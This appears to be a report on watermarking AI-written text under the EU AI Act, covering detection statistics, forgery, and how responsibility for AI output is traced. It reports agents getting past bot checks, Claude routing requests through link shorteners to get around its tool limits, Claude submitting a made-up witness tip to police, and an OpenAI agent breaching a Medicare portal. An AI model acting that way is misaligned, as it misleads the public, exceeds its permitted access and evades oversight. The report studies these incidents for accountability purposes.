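The mark is applied at the model level, so it also appears in text that customers obtain through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It applies worldwide because, according to Anthropic, the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that there is no visible label and no way to turn the mark off. Neither violates Article 50(2), which requires machine-readable marks from providers. A separate paragraph of the Act requires visible labels from those who use AI systems to make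 deepfakes or publish certain texts.

Anthropic warns that for six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the sampling settings from their defaults. These settings control how strongly the model prefers likely words and how many unlikely ones it may consider. Low entropy probably explains part of this but can't explain all of it, because the warning also covers settings that would make the text more varied. An application may therefore produce unmarked text even though nobody meant to remove the mark.

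Claude's mark and the legal duty cover different text. Claude's translations carry the mark because Claude chooses every word, even though the Commission lists translation among the exempt uses. Comments in code can also carry it, even when the guidelines put them outside the duty. A long answer made up of exact facts can fall within the duty but contain too few free choices for a detector to find the mark. Anthropic also warns that a very short passage may not give a reliable signal.

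In early December the text detector was still in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups could apply for access, as could some businesses that need to check their own Claude outputs. This restricted access matches the Code's exception for free-form text. Members of the public can check files for Claude's signed metadata with a free tool, but they can't check a paragraph pasted into an email.

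Anthropic says it marks image files with signed metadata and that nothing in the file itself changes. The Code normally calls for a watermark as well. Anthropic may be relying on an exception or an alternative technique, but its two public explanations don't identify one. It has promised more detailed technical guidance. Neither explanation gives a false-positive rate, a minimum length or a detection rate after editing. The Code requires signatories to measure such things and show them to the authorities on request, but not to publish them, so outsiders can't yet compare Claude's mark with the research results on SynthID.

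### What other providers have disclosed

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code that covers marking. The European Commission's (2026) list includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some other signatories sell marking or detection tools and don't run generative systems of their own. DeepSeek and Midjourney aren't on the list, but the Act applies to companies that offer generative systems in the EU whether or not they sign.

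The list doesn't include technical details. Google has published the most detail, with papers on both SynthID-Text and SynthID-Image and a large test of the text mark in Gemini. Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also adopted SynthID for its images. Companies that use the same method still can't read each other's marks, because each mark also depends on its key. For example, Anthropic's detector can't recognise Gemini's text, although both companies use versions of SynthID-Text. Until the signatories' detectors work together, someone with a text of unknown origin has to find out which companies might have produced it and ask each one for access to its detector.

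## What a detected or missing mark can prove about responsibility

Suppose an investigator gets access to Anthropic's detector and finds Claude's mark in the messages a romance scammer sent to a victim. The result connects the messages to Claude. To hold somebody responsible, the investigator must also connect Claude to an account, the account to a person, and the person to the harm.

| Step | Evidence it needs | What can break it |
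|---|---|---|
| From mark to model | A detector result with a known false-positive rate | Chance match, forgery, human text that the model only edited |
| From model to account | The provider's logs, or a payload that contains an account number | Deleted logs, no logs at all, an app developer between provider and user |
| From account to person | Login, payment and device records | Shared or stolen accounts, false names |
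| From person to responsible party | The instructions given, what the person knew, how they used the output | A user who acted in good faith, a fault by the developer or a contractor |

Claude's mark helps only with the first step. A 32-bit user number would help with the second, but it often wouldn't be enough to identify the user. If the scammer used an app built on Claude, the account belongs to the app's developer, and only the developer's records can lead to the user. Each step also adds doubt. If each of the four is 95% certain and their errors are independent, the whole chain is only 81% certain. Anthropic says the mark doesn't change who is legally responsible for an output.

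### When the detector finds a mark

The reliability of a positive result depends on how common marked text is among the texts checked:

odds that a flagged text is marked = odds before the check × detection rate / false-positive rate

Suppose a platform checks 10 million posts, 1% of them carry Claude's mark, and the detector finds 90% of the marked posts. The detector correctly flags 90,000 posts. The next table shows how many of the 9.9 million unmarked posts it wrongly flags.

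| False-positive rate | Unmarked posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,000 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 99% |
| 1 in a million | about 10 | 99.99% |

When very few posts are marked, most flags from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate are wrong. Lowering that rate to one in a million while still catching 90% of marked posts requires posts nearly three times as long, if the detector adds up evidence token by token. An investigator who already has good reason to suspect a text can use a weaker detector. If the text is as likely to be marked as not before the check, a flag from the 1% detector is right 99% of the time.

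Even a correct detection doesn't show how much the model contributed. Anthropic says its detector can't tell text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a communications team that uses Claude to clean up or translate a press release its own staff drafted. The resulting document may test as AI text. The title of a United Nations University commentary, *Provenance, Not Proof*, fairly describes such a result.

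The strength of the mark depends on how many of the words the model chose, which can differ greatly from the model's share of the ideas. A threatening letter that a person wrote and Claude translated carries as strong a mark as one Claude composed. If Claude plans a fraud and a person writes it up, the text may carry no mark. A longer payload could record that the user asked for a translation, but then the provider would have to classify every request correctly.

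### When the detector finds nothing

If half of 1,000 texts are machine-made and 30% of those keep a readable mark, a detector with no false positives finds 150 marks. The remaining 850 texts include 350 machine-made ones, so a text without a mark is still about 41% likely to be machine-made. The likelihood was 50% before the check, so a missing mark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

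In general, if a share π of all texts is machine-made and a share r of those has a readable mark,

chance that an unmarked text is machine-made = π(1 − r) / (1 − πr)

| Machine-made texts with a readable mark | If half of all texts are machine-made | If nine in ten are machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 86% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

The share of machine-made text with a readable mark, r, is the share that comes from systems that mark their outputs multiplied by the fraction of those marks that remain readable. Better codes and longer texts can raise only the second number. If marking systems produce 60% of machine-made text and half of their marks remain readable, r is 30%. A mark that nobody could remove would raise r to 60%, but if half the texts being checked are machine-made, an unmarked text would still have a 29% chance of being machine-made.

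### Developers who don't mark and models that users control

The share of machine-made text that comes from systems that mark their output is hard to estimate. Anthropic put the number of signatories to the EU's Code of Practice at around 190 in August 2026, but they differ enormously in how much text their systems produce, and some produce none. A signatory also doesn't necessarily mark every kind of output. Google and Anthropic mark text, while Axios reported before the December deadline that OpenAI's efforts focused mainly on images and audio.

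Open-weight models leave a more lasting gap. Their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's probabilities, so that others can run the model on their own computers. A mark like SynthID-Text comes from the software that draws each word, not from the weights, and whoever runs a downloaded model controls that software. They can draw words with ordinary random numbers instead, which leaves the output unmarked.

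A developer could instead train the model to produce the mark even with ordinary random sampling. But a user can train the model further, which may weaken the mark.

Even an indestructible mark in an open-weight model would identify only the model, not who ran it. Thousands of people might be running the same model, and the developer would have no logs of what they did with it. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports on AI agents seen on the public internet, includes an October 2026 case in which agents tried to get past bot checks and register with the EPA, the US environmental regulator, during public benchmark runs. The case involved Grok 4.5 as well as MiniMax and GLM models, two families with open-weight releases. Knowing the models narrows the search in a case like this, but anyone with enough computing power could have run the open ones.

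### Marked text with a changed meaning

Forging a mark means making it appear on content that the marked system didn't produce in that form. Someone can do this by editing a genuine output, without knowing the key. Under Gumbel sampling, a 1,000-token answer with an even choice between two words at every step has an expected score of about 1,500, sixteen standard deviations above the 1,000 expected of unmarked text. If each token's random numbers depend on the four tokens before it, changing "safe" to "unsafe" affects the scores of five tokens and lowers the expected total by only about 2.5.

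Any mark that tolerates edits can survive an edit that reverses the text's meaning. A detector that tolerates changes to 10% of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer must accept every text that differs from the original in up to 100 tokens, including some with the opposite meaning. Putting the mark in the meaning of each sentence may not help much, because an encoder can give "the drug is safe" and "the drug is unsafe" similar representations.

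A document can also mix marked and unmarked passages. If Claude wrote half of the 1,000 tokens and someone else wrote the rest, the expected score is 1,250, still eight standard deviations above chance. A detector that gives one result for the whole document would link the document to Claude even if the other author wrote the libellous paragraph. Testing that paragraph alone would be fairer, but it may be too short to give a clear result.

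Forgery also weakens genuine marks as evidence, because a person who published a model's harmful answer can claim that someone else changed it. A digital signature would show whether a file had been changed. For text outside a signed file, the best evidence is the provider's own copy of the answer, if it kept one.

### Records that don't depend on the host

Signed metadata, provider logs and agent identifiers can all hold a full user number, regardless of the output's entropy. But each works only if someone keeps accurate records and is willing to share them.

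| Record | What it can identify | Whose cooperation it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Tool, time and, if included, a person | The signer and every service that handles the file | A service drops it, or someone copies only the content |
| Provider log | Account, prompt, time and full answer | The provider | Short retention, refusal, a model that users run themselves |
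| Agent identifier | The operator, and possibly the user | The operator, the issuer and the website | An agent sends requests without it, or the website doesn't check |

A valid signature on metadata doesn't show that the signer's statements are true, so a reader has to trust the signer. In CREATe's *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), Lilian Edwards, an honorary professor at Glasgow University, prefers signed metadata for images but accepts that it doesn't work for text that people copy and paste.

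If a provider logs its outputs, an investigator can give it a suspicious text, and the provider can search the log for the closest match. The matching record can reveal the account, the prompt and any later changes to the wording. But if a thousand accounts received the same sentence, the search returns all of them. Searching by meaning can also find paraphrased answers, though the risk of a false match grows with the size of the log.

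Searching logs for misconduct is much harder without a particular text to start from. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated graphics processors. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Looking up one known passage should cost far less. Either way, the company is searching for evidence that may embarrass it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the search was complete.

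An agent identifier works more like a number plate. An operator registers a public key with an issuer that has checked who the operator is. The operator's software then signs each request the agent sends, together with the time and the website's address, so that nobody can reuse the signature later or elsewhere. The website looks up the key to identify the responsible operator, even if the request is a single click. The operator can also make the user traceable by adding an account code that only the operator's records link to a person.

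The agent shouldn't be able to choose whether to attach the identifier. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Claude had sent requests through link-shortening services during tests to get around limits on its tools. An operator would therefore have to sign requests at a gateway that the agent can't bypass. Malicious operators could still send unsigned requests, and websites would have to decide whether to refuse these, which would also block ordinary visitors who have no identifier.

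### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Claude wrote as a made-up witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the case page, and asked the police to get in touch.

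The name and contact fields on the tip were blank, the notification email went to spam, and nobody at the police department read the tip. Anthropic found it on 28 September while reviewing its own test transcripts, and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. Officers then found the tip in their records. The police learned its source only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, reviewed them and reported what it found.

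The tip almost certainly had no mark, because nearly four weeks later Anthropic was still describing the text watermark as a feature of future models and working to add it to older ones. Haiku 4.5 now supports the mark.

Suppose the model had already carried the mark. The tip was about 35 words, or roughly 40 tokens, a fifth of the length at which the EU's Code requires a watermark. Under Gumbel sampling, unmarked text this long scores about 40, give or take 6. If Claude had four equally likely words at every step, the marked tip would score about 83 and be easy to detect. If it had only ten choices in the whole tip, each between two equally likely words, the expected score would be 45, which is within the normal range for unmarked text. The tip was mostly stock phrases, so the lower figure is probably closer. A user number would have been even harder to recover, since working systems need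 about 200 tokens to carry 24 bits.

Somebody would also have had to suspect the tip and run it through the detector. A positive result would have shown that Claude was involved, but not that the tip came from Anthropic's own test. Claude would also have been involved if a genuine witness had asked it to translate a statement into English. An agent identifier attached to the form could have revealed the test at once, if Anthropic had used one and the website had checked it.

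The transcript also contained evidence about responsibility that no mark could carry. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive". According to Novaknown, those rules did not forbid submitting a form. Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing example content for the task. Novaknown objects that the police received a first-person sighting, whatever the model was trying to do. Both points matter for deciding who was at fault, and an investigator would need the instructions as well as the tip to judge them.

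### The breach of the Medicare portal

The second case involved hardly any prose. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and staff noticed the message the next day.

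Again, the developer's log identified the source. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an inquiry that the breach might never have become known without the email. OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation, and apologised.

A text mark could have done very little here. According to OpenAI's email, the agent got the server to run instructions sent through its public interface, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file. Computer instructions and a tiny file leave few free choices in which to hide a mark. A mark in the agent's actions wouldn't have helped Services Australia either, because the agency saw only the requests to its own server.

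Identifying the agent also didn't establish what it had done. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's archived code directed visitors to a guest entrance that needed no password, so the agent might just have followed the site's directions. At that point, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. The documents published in November make an intrusion more likely, since they include OpenAI's description of the weakness and show that Services Australia confirmed a vulnerability. A complete log would be better evidence than either account.

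Outsiders have had some success tracing agent activity without a developer's help. Martin describes how Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records of web scans to connect attacks on other sites in May and June to groups of agents that researchers had already attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI said that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was investigating. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers searched for the odd names and repeated phrases that agents had left in posts, and found likely activity on at least 14 websites. They couldn't connect the activity on most of the new sites to any company.

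Marks might have helped those volunteers. The agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and thousands of short posts marked with the same key could together provide strong evidence even if no single post did. This would require the developer to mark text from unreleased models as well as products, and to give outsiders access to a detector. A website can sometimes also recognise which model is driving an agent from the pattern of its clicks and pauses, but if the model is widely used, this doesn't show who is operating the agent.

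The last step of the chain, deciding who is at fault, can remain disputed even when the first three are certain. The Next Web reports that a misconfiguration let four Claude models reach the open internet during tests, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases. Nobody doubts which models acted or who owned them, but the fault could lie with the partner, Anthropic or both.

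Both companies have told Australia's parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report such incidents. After the breach, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet produced the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which considers reporting obligations alongside criminal offences. In both incidents, notification came months after the event, so a reporting deadline would have made more difference than a mark. Meeting the deadline would still depend on developers finding the incidents in their own records.

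### Whether marks are worth having

The case for marks is largely that they add little overhead and that most people make little effort to remove them. Anthropic reports that its watermark has a negligible effect on speed and uses no extra tokens, so the price doesn't change. Suppose 100 students hand in essays written by Claude, and 80 change nothing while 20 rewrite the text thoroughly. A detector that finds 95% of the unchanged essays and 10% of the rewritten ones would find 78 in all.

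Marks can also provide evidence when other methods fail. Suppose metadata survives in 40% of a set of image files and a hidden mark in 50%. If the losses are independent, 70% of the files keep at least one. Text copied from a chat carries no metadata, so the mark may be the only evidence available to someone without the provider's logs.

Edwards defends marking even text that Claude only helped with. The EU's rule is meant to warn readers that a text may be artificial, not to tell them who wrote it, and Edwards argues that it would be nearly useless if marks were allowed only on entirely machine-made text. But Edwards doubts that such duties achieve much, because ordinary users will accept automatic marks while "the unscrupulous will evade them". On that view, most of the 78 essays are among the least serious cases.

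Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that marks will mainly burden people who use AI well. A writer who asks a model to check a draft and one who publishes whatever it produces can both test positive, because the test gives only a yes or no and doesn't show how the model was used. Masnick worries that people hostile to any AI use will treat a positive result as proof of cheating. Non-native English speakers and some disabled people would be especially at risk, since they may rely on such help for ordinary writing.

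In the CREATe post, Edwards replies that wrong inferences from a mark are a problem of social norms, and that Anthropic has been open about the mark's limits. Masnick concedes part of the technical point, since separating generated from edited text would be complicated and light edits often leave too little signal to detect. Neither answer would help a student whose school accuses them over a translated essay. Educational organisations can apply to use Anthropic's detector, but the student can't, so they have no independent way to check the result.

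Privacy is a stronger objection to marks that name people than to marks like Claude's. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights group. A filmmaker who has never used AI records a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation. By default, her editing software has attached her account details to the file as signed metadata, so the clip arrives with her name on it. WITNESS also warns that checking a file's credentials can leave a record of who viewed it, and that a government could require journalists to attach their identities without changing the technical standard.

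WITNESS nevertheless supports transparency rules for AI, and wants safeguards against these risks. A careful filmmaker can inspect metadata and delete it, but a hidden 32-bit user number would be harder to notice and would survive copying. Anyone who could read the number and had the account register might identify an anonymous source. Claude's mark and file credentials avoid that danger because they contain no user identity, but for the same reason the investigator in the romance scam still needs Anthropic's records to find the account.
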